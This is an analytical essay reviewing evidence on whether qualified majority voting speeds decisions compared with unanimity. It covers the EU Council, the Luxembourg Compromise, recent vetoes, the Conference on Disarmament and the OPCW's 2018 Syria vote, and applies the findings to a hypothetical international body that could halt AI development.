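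König (2008) replied to these criticisms in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, objecting that neither theory nor evidence justified assuming that an effect changes with the logarithm of time. König also questioned the Thatcher effect. Judging by party manifestos, the British government was seldom at the extreme on agriculture or trade in the Thatcher years, and a variable for a period cannot separate the effect of a change of prime minister from that of German unification or other events at the time.

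König's main objection was to the use of directives alone. The Council's agenda separates items that ministers approve without discussion from items that they discuss, which gives a rough measure of controversy. König concluded that directives were no more controversial than regulations. The published counts, added up for the whole period from 1984 to 2003, only partly support this:

| Type of law | Proposals | Discussed by ministers | Share |
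|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | 1,044 | 235 | 23% |
| Regulations | 5,358 | 822 | 15% |
| Decisions | 2,073 | 209 | 10% |

Most of the controversial proposals were regulations, so König was right that directives are an incomplete sample. But Golub was also right that directives are more contentious, since a directive was about one and a half times as likely as a regulation to need discussion.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the sample. Schulz and König studied 1984 to 1994. For those years, Golub's estimate for directives implies that unanimity took only about 1.15 times as long as QMV. Some of the gap between 1.15 and 4.8 must come from differences between the models. The rest probably comes from routine regulations and decisions, which the Council can pass very quickly once no single government can hold them up. An AI halt body would make few such routine decisions, so Golub's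 smaller estimate may be the better guide.

König notes that all the studies by the two camps agree on the direction of both main effects, with QMV speeding up decisions and the Parliament slowing them down. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies cover much of the same history, in which the two reforms usually arrived together.

### Before and after the Lisbon Treaty

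The Lisbon Treaty, which came into force on 1 December 2009, allowed a more careful comparison because it changed the rules for some treaty articles but not others. Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, used 1,038 legislative proposals from 2005 to 2011 to compare the two groups. The articles whose rules stayed the same show how much speed would have varied without the change.

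Häge measured the time until the Council's first recorded decision. Under codecision, a law may go through two or three readings, so timing the whole process would make codecision look slow simply because it has more stages.

| Voting rule for the article | Proposals before / after Lisbon | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from unanimity to QMV | 59 / 31 | 580 days | 596 days |
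| Unanimity throughout | 91 / 16 | 362 days | 330 days |
| QMV throughout | 595 / 246 | 433 days | 449 days |

The move to qualified majority voting (QMV) did not make decisions faster. The 16-day increase in decision time could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79), and decisions under articles that had QMV throughout slowed by the same amount.

The table also shows that a simple comparison of voting rules can mislead. Before Lisbon, proposals under articles that kept unanimity took less time than those under articles that had QMV throughout. But many of the QMV proposals also had to go through codecision, while the Parliament often had only a consultative role when the Council needed unanimity.

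Codecision is also the main reason to doubt Häge's null result. Of the 90 proposals whose voting rule changed, 71 concerned justice and home affairs, and most of those moved from consultation to codecision at the same time, so codecision could have slowed them enough to hide any increase in speed from QMV.

Agriculture and fisheries give a rough estimate of how large that hidden gain would have to be. This area already had QMV, so Lisbon changed only the Parliament's role, and the median time rose from 223 days to more than 544, at least 2.4 times as long. If codecision slowed justice and home affairs by the same factor, QMV must have cut the time by more than half, because the total barely changed. Unanimity would then take about 2.4 times as long as QMV, close to König's 2.1.

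This calculation is valid only if codecision affects farm subsidies and police cooperation in the same way, which is far from certain. Only ten proposals in Häge's data came under articles where the voting rule changed and codecision applied throughout. Those under QMV were faster, as theory predicts, but Häge rightly considers ten too few to support a conclusion.

Häge also ran a conventional survival model on the same 1,038 proposals, and it showed a large and significant benefit from QMV. But the model relied on the assumption that the two effects were separate and constant to estimate results for combinations of rules that hardly existed in the data. Häge suspects that earlier studies had the same problem and recommends reserving judgement on the effect of the voting rule until someone can isolate it.

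Another approach is to test whether the overall pace of legislation changed after each treaty. Bølstad and Cross did this in a study described in the University of Oslo's *Have the EU's reforms increased legislative efficiency?* They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a reform, and found that only one of the Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon treaties had made the EU legislate faster. This method measures a treaty's total effect, so it does not need to separate QMV from codecision, but it cannot isolate the effect of either.

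### The missing proposals after 2004

Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, studied 1,124 directives that the EU adopted between 1990 and 2019. They found that the Council's choice between unanimity and qualified majority voting (QMV) made no difference to speed after 2004. They also found that a 2007 agreement between the Council and the Parliament sped up legislation more than most treaty reforms did, by making informal three-way negotiations with the Commission routine.

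Their data contain only adopted directives. A proposal that a government blocked until the Commission withdrew it does not appear at all, although it is the clearest example of what a veto can do. In principle, leaving out such proposals could hide the whole effect of the voting rule. Suppose that the Council receives 100 proposals under each rule:

| Outcome | QMV | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in the first year | 60 | 30 |
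| Adopted in the second year | 20 | 10 |
| Adopted later | 10 | 5 |
| Never adopted | 10 | 55 |

The Council adopted twice as many proposals under qualified majority voting (QMV), but under both rules, two-thirds of the adopted proposals passed in the first year. A researcher who looked only at adopted proposals would therefore conclude that the rule made no difference.

Schulz and König's estimates allow a more realistic test. For proposals like the 1988 regulation in the earlier example, with the Parliament only consulted, their model predicts that the Council would adopt 84% within four years under QMV and 56% under unanimity. The median time to adoption among those adopted would be about 161 days under QMV and 390 days under unanimity. Leaving out proposals not adopted within four years would therefore reduce the apparent effect from a factor of 4.8 to a factor of 2.4.

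The omission could thus explain much of a null result, but probably not all of it if the true effect were still that large. Kaveshnikov and Domanov report the null result only for the years after 2004, which suggests that the voting rule mattered before then. Their data leave out failed proposals in both periods, so the omission alone could explain the change only if vetoes had begun to block proposals that they previously only delayed.

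Including pending proposals solves only part of the problem. Golub's 1999 model covers 1,141 directives, which equals the total minus the 121 that the Commission withdrew. Schulz and König kept all undecided proposals and noted that some long-pending ones were probably rejections in practice, since the Council can shelve a proposal by not acting. No model can include proposals that the Commission never made because it expected a veto.

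The null result may also be due to a shortage of cases under unanimity. In *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi (2025) collected 1,154 legislative decisions that the Council made between 2010 and 2021, of which only 103 (about 9%) required unanimity. If the same share applied to the 288 decisions on directives in the data, only about 26 would have required unanimity in twelve years. A study with so few cases could easily miss even a substantial effect.

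Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi also timed 968 proposals, from the Commission's adoption of the text to its signing by the Council and the Parliament. They took 586 days on average. Directives took longest, at 759 days, compared with 555 for regulations and 351 for decisions. Laws on justice and home affairs took 724 days, while those on the economy took 435.

These recent figures cannot settle the question about the voting rule, because they exclude laws that do not need the Parliament's signature, where unanimity is more common. They also do not show that the EU has become almost four times slower since Schulz and König measured a median of 156 days. A few very long delays affect a mean more than a median, and the earlier data included thousands of routine measures.

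The evidence for a benefit from QMV is therefore stronger for the 1970s and 1980s than for today. The recent evidence is too thin to show whether the effect has disappeared or whether the cases still decided by unanimity are too few and too unrepresentative to reveal it.

### Enlargement and the predicted gridlock

The EU's enlargement gave researchers a chance to test voting theory. Under that theory, enlargement should have slowed the Council down, because it reduced the share of voting combinations that pass a proposal and could widen the gridlock interval (the range of policies that cannot change).

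| Enlargement | Share of combinations that pass under QMV | Measured effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Greece in 1981, Spain and Portugal in 1986 | Fell to 9.8% | None (Golub, 1999) |
| Austria, Finland and Sweden in 1995 | 9.8% to 7.8% | Slower (Kaveshnikov and Domanov) |
| Twelve countries in 2004 and 2007 | 7.8% to about 2% | No significant effect (Kaveshnikov and Domanov) |

The results do not match the predictions. The largest proportional fall in the share of passing combinations had no measurable effect on speed, while a much smaller fall in 1995 coincided with slower decisions. Golub's 2007 study found that enlargement had increased speed. König, by contrast, expected the countries that joined from 2004 to slow the EU down if their positions were far from those of existing members, unless the Council also lowered its voting threshold.

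König's expectation and the later finding can both be reasonable, because adding members does not necessarily increase the distance between them. König's data showed delays when the most extreme governments moved further apart. In the spatial model, a new member whose position falls within the existing range does not widen the gridlock interval under unanimity.

Golub suggests another reason why enlargement slowed legislation less than expected. Before joining, a country must accept existing EU law and show that it can apply it, and every current member must agree to admit it. The EU therefore tends to enlarge when applicants and members have already moved closer together. Golub used this argument in 1999 to predict that the 1995 enlargement would cause less delay than theory implied. The later finding of a slowdown counts somewhat against that prediction, but the absence of one after 2004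 fits the argument well.

The data on enlargement have the same gaps as the data on voting rules. Kaveshnikov and Domanov's data would not include proposals that failed because a new member blocked them, and the Commission may have stopped proposing laws that the larger Council was unlikely to pass. Even so, these studies give little reason to think that a council becomes slow just because it has many members.

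An AI halt body could not choose its members as carefully as the EU does, because it would need the states capable of training frontier systems, however much their preferences differed. König's results suggest that these differences would delay its decisions more than the number of member states would.

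## Whether voting rules matter when votes are rarely taken

Most studies of how fast the EU makes decisions classify each proposal by the voting rule in the treaty, but governments often ignore that rule. *All Roads Lead Away from Rome?* (Kleine 2008) calls it a "troubling puzzle" that member states almost never vote and seek unanimous agreement instead, even though the treaties provide for majority voting. If ministers always negotiate until everyone agrees, QMV works like unanimity in practice. Something else, such as easier subjects, would then have to explain why decisions under QMV are faster.

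However, the possibility of a vote can affect bargaining even when no vote is taken. A government that expects to lose may settle for a small concession and join the majority, and the record will then show unanimous agreement. Golub calls this effect the "shadow of the vote". Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, compare it to nuclear deterrence, whose effect can't be measured by counting detonations. Few votes could mean that the rule is useless, or that it works so well that opponents give in early.

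### The Luxembourg Compromise

The longest argument about this concerns the EU's forerunner, the European Economic Community, in the 1960s and 1970s. Under its founding treaty, QMV was due to replace unanimity in many fields on 1 January 1966. In June 1965 President de Gaulle ordered French officials to boycott the Council. France later proposed that the Council should not vote if any member said the question was vital to it. The other five governments offered to try hard for unanimity in such cases but would not rule out a majority decision if that failed.

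Under the Luxembourg Compromise, members of the EEC Council would try "within a reasonable time" to find solutions that all could accept when very important interests were at stake (*Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council*, 1966). France added that in such cases discussion must continue until everyone agreed, but all six governments noted that they differed on what to do if agreement failed. A British minister later told Parliament that the Compromise was a practical understanding that did not formally change any treaty article (Hansard, 1974).

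Five of the six governments therefore never formally accepted a veto, but many scholars believe they accepted one in practice. Golub and Ovádek quote two of them. Moravcsik described the result as "de facto unanimous voting even where QMV was authorized", and thought it lasted until the treaty reform of 1986. Teasdale estimated that governments formally invoked the Compromise only about ten times in fifteen years, but that hundreds of Commission proposals still came to nothing.

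The evidence for this view is mostly officials' recollections of how often ministers voted, and they conflict. A former Belgian ambassador put the number of majority decisions at six to ten between 1966 and 1974 and about 35 over the next five years, but he joined the committee of ambassadors only in 1982. The Commission reported that majority voting had become "standard practice" by 1977, while a senior Council lawyer remembered only a few votes each year before 1980.

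The Commission also counted blocked proposals in 1974 and found only five that were subject to qualified majority voting but improperly held up by vetoes. This is hard to reconcile with Teasdale's figure of hundreds, although the Commission may not have counted proposals it had already given up on.

### The 1974 Paris summit as a test

In December 1974 the heads of government met in Paris and announced that they would renounce the practice of making every decision depend on unanimous consent. Golub and Ovádek used this announcement to test whether the Luxembourg Compromise had disabled QMV. They compared the speed of proposals under QMV and unanimity before and after the summit, which could have produced three patterns:

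| What happened | QMV before the summit | QMV after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| The Compromise disabled QMV and the summit restored it | No faster than unanimity | Faster |
| The Compromise disabled QMV and the summit changed nothing | No faster | No faster |
| QMV worked all along | Faster | Faster |

The study covers 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, 785 from before the announcement and 831 from after it, and follows them until the start of 1981. No country joined during that time, and no treaty reform changed the voting rules. Only about 20% of the directives came under qualified majority voting, but about 70% of all the proposals did, which contradicts Moravcsik's claim that the summit had little effect because nearly all decisions formally required unanimity.

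Golub and Ovádek used a Cox model, a form of survival analysis that makes no assumption about how a proposal's basic chance of adoption changes as it ages. They let the effect of QMV change with age and tested whether it differed after the summit. Before the summit, the estimated effect on the hazard rate was:

*multiplier for QMV = exp(−0.343 + 0.196 × ln(days pending))*

The exponent is 0.154 lower after the summit. The table shows how much QMV raised the hazard rate compared with unanimity in the same period, rounded to the nearest five points. The post-summit figures are calculated from the published coefficients.

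| Age of the proposal | Before the summit | After the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 30% | 10% |
| Three months | 70% | 45% |
| Twelve months | 125% | 95% |

The results match the third pattern. QMV was faster both before and after the summit, and the apparent fall in its effect could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the multiplier runs from a 36% decrease to a 14% increase, so the summit is unlikely to have increased QMV's effect much.

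When Golub and Ovádek ran the model separately for each type of law, the effect of QMV did not change as proposals aged.

| Type of law | Proposals in the model | Increase in hazard rate before | Increase after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | 196 | 405% | 115% |
| Regulations | 963 | 43% | 36% |
| Decisions | 389 | 58% | 33% |

For the period after the summit, the article gives increases of 230% for directives and 25% for regulations. Those figures seem to compare QMV after the summit with unanimity before it, whereas the table compares the two rules within the same period.

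The large figure for directives is very uncertain, because only about 40 directives in the data came under QMV. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about twice the hazard rate under unanimity to about twelve times. The difference between directives and regulations may also explain why the effect of QMV grew as proposals aged in the combined model. Directives took longer, so they probably made up a larger share of the proposals still pending after a year, and QMV seemed to help them most.

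### What the speed difference proves

The before-and-after comparison is better evidence about the effect of the summit than about the shadow of the vote, the idea that the possibility of a vote speeds agreement. The main models adjust for the type of law and the Parliament's role but not for subject, so they don't rule out the selection problem that QMV may have covered easier subjects. If it did, laws under QMV would have passed sooner both before and after the summit, even if every government had a veto in practice.

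Governments' own beliefs in 1974 are another difficulty. The threat of a vote works only if the government facing it thinks the others might call one. But Golub and Ovádek found that member states and the Commission widely believed that governments were abusing the veto and that QMV had little effect. If ministers thought no vote would come, a lone opponent had no reason to give in.

Golub and Ovádek acknowledge this conflict between perceptions and measured speed but do not resolve it. Ministers may have remembered a few bitter disputes better than the many proposals that passed without trouble.

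### Ireland's fish

Golub and Ovádek also traced one negotiation through the archives. In April 1975 the Commission proposed suspending or reducing customs duties on 31 products, mostly fish, fruit and nuts. It based the proposal on Article 43 of the treaty, which allowed QMV. But the Council had always preferred Article 28, which nearly always required unanimity. Ireland strongly opposed lower duties on at least six fish products.

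A month later, a senior Commission official, Klaus Meyer, wrote that Ireland was in "a minority of one" and had begun to consider a compromise. Meyer thought that the prospect of a vote had "served to expedite agreement". Ireland gave way on fresh salmon, salted salmon and crawfish tails, but it also won some concessions:

| Product | Proposed duty | Adopted duty |
|---|---|---|
| Mackerel | 12% | 15% |
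| Herring | 8% | 12% |
| Canned salmon | 5% | Dropped from the proposal |
| Fresh salmon | 0% | 0% |
| Salted salmon | 4% | 4% |
| Crawfish tails | 10% | 10% |

The Council adopted the measure after nine weeks, but under Article 28. The Netherlands preferred Article 43 but accepted the change, partly to get a quick agreement. Italy opposed lower duties on bitter oranges and had them removed from the proposal despite Dutch and British objections.

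Ireland's retreat on three products fits the shadow of the vote, since a state with a secure veto could have held out on all of them. But Meyer worked for the Commission, which wanted more majority voting, and the memo contains at least one error. It listed Germany as a supporter of Article 43, while the Council's records show that Germany had not taken a side. Ireland may also have given way because it was tired of being alone, or because it cared less about crawfish than about herring. The case makes the mechanism believable but cannot show how common it was.

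### When the Council changes the rule

The Council often changed the legal basis of tariff proposals. Golub and Ovádek found 28 proposals on agricultural tariffs in these four years. Before the summit, the Commission based 11 of them on QMV, and the Council switched 10 of those to unanimity. After the summit, the Council switched 9 of 10 such proposals. According to Kleine, members can change a Commission proposal only unanimously, so even governments that wanted majority voting had to agree to these switches.

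Golub and Ovádek code each proposal by the rule the Commission first proposed. Their main model would therefore count these 19 proposals as QMV, although the Council adopted them under unanimity. This could understate how much longer decisions take under unanimity. Suppose that decisions take 100 days under QMV and 300 days under unanimity, and that the Commission proposes 100 measures under QMV but the Council switches 20 of them to unanimity. The measures coded as QMV would then average 140 days, and unanimity would appear to take 2.1 times as long instead of three times.

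The error could also make majority voting look more effective than it was. The tariff proposals based on QMV took only 93 days on average before the summit and 100 days after it, so counting them as QMV would have this effect if most proposals under unanimity took longer. Golub and Ovádek report these switches only for tariffs, which they chose because the legal basis was in dispute, so switches may have been far rarer for other subjects.

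Coding by the final rule could be worse, because governments might insist on unanimity for the proposals they dislike most. That would move the hardest cases into the unanimity group and exaggerate the benefit of QMV. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug, and they often keep those patients in their original trial group. Coding by the first rule likewise measures the effect of proposing a law under QMV, including any attempt by governments to avoid a vote. This may be the more useful number for anyone designing an organization, because its members could try to avoid votes too.

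*The Impact of Renunciation of Consensus on the Speed of Legislative Process* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov, 2025) covers 2,546 directives and regulations that the EU adopted between 1994 and 2019. It separates laws under QMV that the Council passed by consensus from those that went to a recorded vote.

Where the Parliament was only consulted, laws that required unanimity took substantially longer than laws that allowed qualified majority voting (QMV). Under QMV, laws took about as long whether ministers voted or agreed by consensus, so decisions were faster when a vote was possible, even if nobody called one. This is the clearest evidence for the shadow of the vote, although governments reserved unanimity for more sensitive subjects, which may also have slowed decisions, and the data leave out failed proposals.

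Where the Parliament had an equal say, laws adopted by consensus passed sooner than those that went to a vote. Kaveshnikov and Domanov interpret votes as a sign of deeper disagreement, which would slow a proposal down anyway. The result therefore does not show that voting causes delay.

### How often governments outvote each other

Since the Lisbon Treaty, the Council has had to publish its votes on laws, so researchers no longer have to rely on officials' memories. In *The State of Consensus in the EU*, written for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024) analyzed more than 1,300 public votes up to September 2023. No state voted against in almost 83% of these votes, and every state voted in favor in 64%.

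These figures support Kleine's observation that governments prefer to agree, but they also show that the Council sometimes overrules objections. In about one vote in six, at least one government voted against the law and it still passed. The United Kingdom was on the losing side 167 times, or in 16% of the votes held while it was a member, compared with five times for France. Since Brexit, Hungary has been in the minority most often.

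Agreement also varies by field:

| Field | Votes with no state against, before Brexit | Since Brexit |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 85% | 93% |
| Justice and home affairs | 80% | 70% |
| Environment | 70% | 58% |

The Council rarely outvotes four or more states, even when the majority is large enough to do so. Von Ondarza and Stürzer found no vote in which Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were all outvoted, which suggests that negotiations continue when all four object. The threat of a vote therefore probably puts much more pressure on one or two governments than on a larger group.

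Recent figures suggest that governments have become more willing to dissent. *Backsliding Populist Governments in the Council* (Coman 2024) found that 71% of laws were passed by consensus between 2020 and 2022, but only 53% (46 of 86) in 2023. *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, an analysis by the consultancy EUmatrix, found that the share of unanimous decisions had fallen from over 70% to below 60% by March 2025. The sharpest divisions were over the budget, the environment and migration. If ministers follow a norm of consensus, it evidently does not stop them from outvoting one another in a large share of cases.

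The records still leave out much of the conflict. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, explain that the SWP's data mostly cover final votes on laws. Most other votes remain secret, including those on the Council's negotiating position and on sanctions. A yes vote can also hide opposition. Coman cites Novak's finding that opponents often stay silent because a formal vote would reveal who had lost.

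Failed proposals are an even larger gap in the published votes. Häge notes in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* that the Council holds a formal vote on a proposal only when it is sure it will pass. Häge has traced internal documents for all legislative proposals between 2004 and 2025 to find those that stalled, which should measure blocking better than the published votes do.

### Whether the threat must be credible

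Governments act as if the voting rule matters. When the Council was preparing to reform asylum policy by qualified majority vote, Hungary and Poland repeatedly tried to move the question to the European Council, where heads of government decide by unanimity. The other governments refused, and the Council adopted its position by majority vote. Hungary and Poland would have had little reason to seek a different forum if every government already had a veto in the Council.

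Two British disputes suggest that the right to decide by vote has less effect if nobody expects the chair to call one. According to Hansard (1999), in July 1978 Britain refused to accept a majority decision on fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroes, saying that a fundamental national interest was at stake. Germany, which chaired the Council, did not push for a vote. In May 1982 Britain tried to stop a vote on farm prices because of their effect on its budget contribution. Some governments replied that the Luxembourg Compromise covered only interests directly related to the subject under discussion. Belgium, then in the chair, called the vote and Britain lost. Prime Minister Thatcher told Parliament that this was "quite without precedent" (Hansard 1982).

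The treaty had not changed between the two disputes, but after 1982 a government could no longer count on the others to respect such an objection. In Golub's data, the median age of the directives the Council adopted rose sharply in 1982, as it would if ministers had started settling old disputes by majority vote. But governments' views may simply have converged that year, and one vote on farm prices could hardly have cleared the backlog by itself.

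The threat of a vote may also weaken while the written rule stays the same. Golub found that after the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, directives under QMV took 91% longer than before, even after accounting for any delay caused by the Parliament's new powers. Golub suggests that a "veto culture" may have developed, in which ministers again waited for everyone to agree. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so this is little more than a possibility.

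WTO members use their right to vote even more rarely, so India could block the investment agreement in 2024 with little fear of being outvoted. But a lone opponent in the EU knows that majorities have outvoted member states before.

The possibility of a vote therefore probably does influence EU negotiations even when no vote is taken, at least on proposals that only one or two governments oppose. The size of this effect is unknown because no study has fully separated it from the difficulty of the subject. No one has directly tested whether the threat of a vote has to be credible, although the theory depends on it and the cases are consistent with it. If the members of an AI halt body had never outvoted anyone, its majority rule might have little effect in its first serious dispute.

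## Records of blocked and outvoted states in security and technical bodies

A decision to lift an AI halt would resemble a decision on sanctions or chemical weapons more than a typical EU directive. Security decisions are fewer and more varied than laws, so the evidence is mostly individual disputes. Some of these disputes went before two bodies with different voting rules, which helps to separate the effects of the rule from those of disagreement.

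### Counting vetoes in the EU

EU governments decide most foreign policy questions by unanimity. Michal Ovádek counts how often governments block decisions that need everyone's agreement, including budget decisions and steps toward enlargement as well as foreign policy. His count had reached 48 vetoes by March 2026, according to *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026). Hungary had cast 21, Poland 7, and Greece, the Netherlands and Austria 2 each. The count starts in mid-2011, according to *Is the EU's own veto right a leverage tool?* (Heinz, 2026), so the average is a little over three vetoes a year.

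A veto is counted only if somebody makes it public. Ovádek (2025) writes that Hungary "has been reported as blocking" statements and decisions, which leaves out any proposal that a government stopped quietly. It is also unclear what counts as a separate veto, as with the WTO's 102 failed proposals. Magenta (2026) reported that in February 2026 Hungary blocked sanctions on violent Israeli settlers and a 20th package of sanctions on Russia, and withdrew its approval of a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. Hungary blocked the loan again at a summit in March, so a researcher could reasonably count three vetoes or four.

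The count of vetoes excludes threats. Ovádek calls completed vetoes "merely the peak of the iceberg" because the EU often changes its plans to avoid one. The count could therefore fall because governments object less or because other governments give in to threats sooner.

Even a perfect count of vetoes would not show how often unanimity stops the EU from acting. That requires a denominator, the number of decisions that governments adopted under the same rule. Consider two invented five-year periods:

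| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 10 | 5 |
| Decisions adopted by unanimity | 190 | 20 |
| Share of proposals blocked | 5% | 20% |

The second period has half as many vetoes as the first, but governments blocked four times as large a share of proposals. The figure of 48 is given without the total number of decisions that governments could have vetoed. The Russia sanctions suggest that this total could be large. Governments agreed on 19 packages, any of which Hungary could have stopped, before Hungary's veto held up the 20th in February 2026.

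### Hungary before and after the 2026 election

Hungary began using its veto much more often while the voting rule stayed the same. Ovádek counted 18 Hungarian vetoes by March 2025, half of them from October 2023 or later. The rate rose from about one veto every 16 months to one every two months.

The unanimity rule cannot explain that increase. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given governments more to disagree about, and Hungary was also in a dispute with the European Commission over EU funds frozen because of rule-of-law concerns. Patrick Müller of the University of Vienna told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary tried to hide the link between its vetoes and such disputes. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre said that governments often veto decisions close to national elections to show voters that they are standing up to Brussels. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán blocked the Ukraine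 loan less than a month before an election, although he had promised in December not to obstruct it, according to Verfassungsblog's *A Deal Is a Deal* (2026).

But the unanimity rule does explain why one government's motives mattered so much. Under QMV, Hungary would have needed at least three allies to block a decision, and it might have found some. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026) describes Hungary as the most frequent blocker of EU foreign policy but "by no means the only one". A government that shared Hungary's objections could stay silent and let Hungary take the blame.

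Orbán lost the election in April 2026, after 16 years in power. Benton reported in *Is the EU ready to drop unanimous voting?* that observers expected the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, to release the loan and support further sanctions on Russia. But Magyar still opposed any fast track for Ukraine's membership, and *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Hungary used its veto to slow the process again in September. *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (Zoria, 2026) reported that Hungary unblocked half of the remaining negotiations in October, after Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, but kept the last two blocks of talks closed.

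Hungary's blocking therefore seems to have narrowed but not stopped. It is harder to tell whether it has become less frequent. By Ovádek's totals, Hungary added only three vetoes in the year before the election, so a few months without one afterwards would be weak evidence of a decline.

In early September, eleven governments wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, asking for limits on the veto. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* lists them as Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. They wanted governments to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes and to make more use of "constructive abstention", which lets a decision pass without obliging the abstaining state to apply it. They also wanted to examine treaty clauses that allow a switch to qualified majority voting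 (QMV) in selected cases. They wrote that without such changes "we will have legitimacy but no strength". Austria, the Netherlands and Romania have used the veto themselves, according to Ovádek's count.

The main obstacle to extending qualified majority voting (QMV) is that every government must agree, and the treaty excludes decisions with military or defence implications. As Nguyen puts it, "you can only get rid of unanimity with unanimity". Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* reports that Germany led the campaign for QMV and that smaller countries resent the idea because they see unanimity as a possible lifeline.

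### A disarmament conference without a treaty

The Conference on Disarmament has a much worse record than the EU. It is the only standing international forum for negotiating disarmament treaties, and it decides everything by consensus. It has not produced a treaty since its talks on a nuclear test ban ended in 1996. In a March 2022 decision, its members formally recognized a "longstanding impasse" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026).

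The Conference on Disarmament still meets, and in 2024 it held 42 formal and six informal plenary meetings over about 24 weeks (Conference on Disarmament, 2024). It can also agree on what to discuss, and its agenda for 2026 begins with the nuclear arms race (Conference on Disarmament, 2026). But before it can negotiate, it needs a programme of work, which also requires consensus, so one state can prevent a negotiation from starting.

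States can block a proposal at this stage without formally objecting, so a count of formal objections can miss them. In June 2013 the Conference's president, Mohsen Naziri Asl of Iran, proposed a simplified programme of work. Dalbert's *No action on CD/1952* reports that no delegation formally opposed it, but he took no action on it because some members had not accepted it. The members later agreed to set up an informal group to discuss a programme of work. Reaching Critical Will's *The CD takes a decision* comments that sixteen years of deadlock had greatly lowered the standard for what counts as progress.

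Diplomats disagree about whether the consensus rule is to blame for deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament. *Deadlock over disarmament 'not acceptable'* (Global Issues, 2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that year of the "paralysis and deadlock" that had come to define the Conference. Pakistan, which held the presidency at the end of the 2026 session, defended the institution. Its representative argued that if the passengers on a bus cannot agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault, according to *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (Associated Press of Pakistan, 2026). Pakistan is not neutral, because it spent years blocking talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. But its argument has some support, because the Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 under the same rule, so the rule alone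 does not produce deadlock.

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996, and by August 1996 nearly all its members were ready to accept the text. India objected, partly because the text did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. Because the Conference decides by consensus, India was able to stop it from adopting the treaty or even passing it on to the UN. Australia then submitted the same text to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

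The two attempts were only a few weeks apart, the text was identical, and India opposed it both times. The Assembly had many more members than the Conference, which if anything should have made agreement harder. The voting rule is therefore by far the best explanation for why the treaty failed in Geneva and passed in New York.

Adoption did not bring the treaty into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. India and several others on the list, including the United States and China, have not done so. Changing the forum prevented India from blocking the text, but India can still block the treaty's entry into force.

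In 2017 supporters of a complete ban on nuclear weapons avoided the Conference on Disarmament and negotiated at a special UN meeting that could decide by vote. They adopted their treaty by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state joined. Majority voting would probably have given the Conference more treaties since 1996, but it is much less clear that it would have led to fewer weapons.

### The vote on chemical attacks

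Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body set up by the Chemical Weapons Convention, try to reach consensus on important questions. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, as they did in June 2018 in a dispute over Syria.

Until late 2017, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, usually blaming Syrian forces. The investigation needed the Security Council to renew its mandate. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal in November 2017, after investigators had held Syria responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, according to the disarmament blog The Trench. After the veto, the OPCW could still determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who was responsible.

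Britain and its allies responded by asking for a special session of all OPCW members. More than 64 countries approved the request, as Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, reports. The session opened on the morning of 26 June and closed the following evening. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records these votes:

| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
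| Adopt the agenda | 98 | 9 |
| Kazakhstan's amendment | 22 | 76 |
| Belarus's amendment | 23 | 78 |
| Venezuela's amendment | 21 | 78 |
| Iran's amendment | 19 | 79 |
| Burundi's amendment | 23 | 78 |
| British draft decision | 82 | 24 |

The OPCW adopted a British draft decision instructing its staff to set up a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favor of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British draft passed.

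The OPCW's rule on abstentions may have decided the outcome. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 26 abstentions. The OPCW excludes them when it calculates the two-thirds majority, so 82 of 106 votes (77%) was enough. If abstentions had counted as votes, the share would have been 82 of 132 (62%) and the decision would have failed. Under the actual rule, opponents needed 42 votes to block it, 18 more than they had. States that disliked the proposal but did not want to defend Syria could abstain, which made it easier for the proposal to pass.

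The dispute and the main governments involved were much the same in November 2017 and June 2018. Russia ended an investigation by itself in 2017 with its Security Council veto, but in 2018 it lost at the OPCW, where it had no veto, even with 23 other states on its side. The OPCW's new team could name a culprit, but the power to order sanctions stayed with the Council, where Russia kept its veto. *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the decision that OPCW members adopted, recalls that the Council has primary responsibility for international peace.

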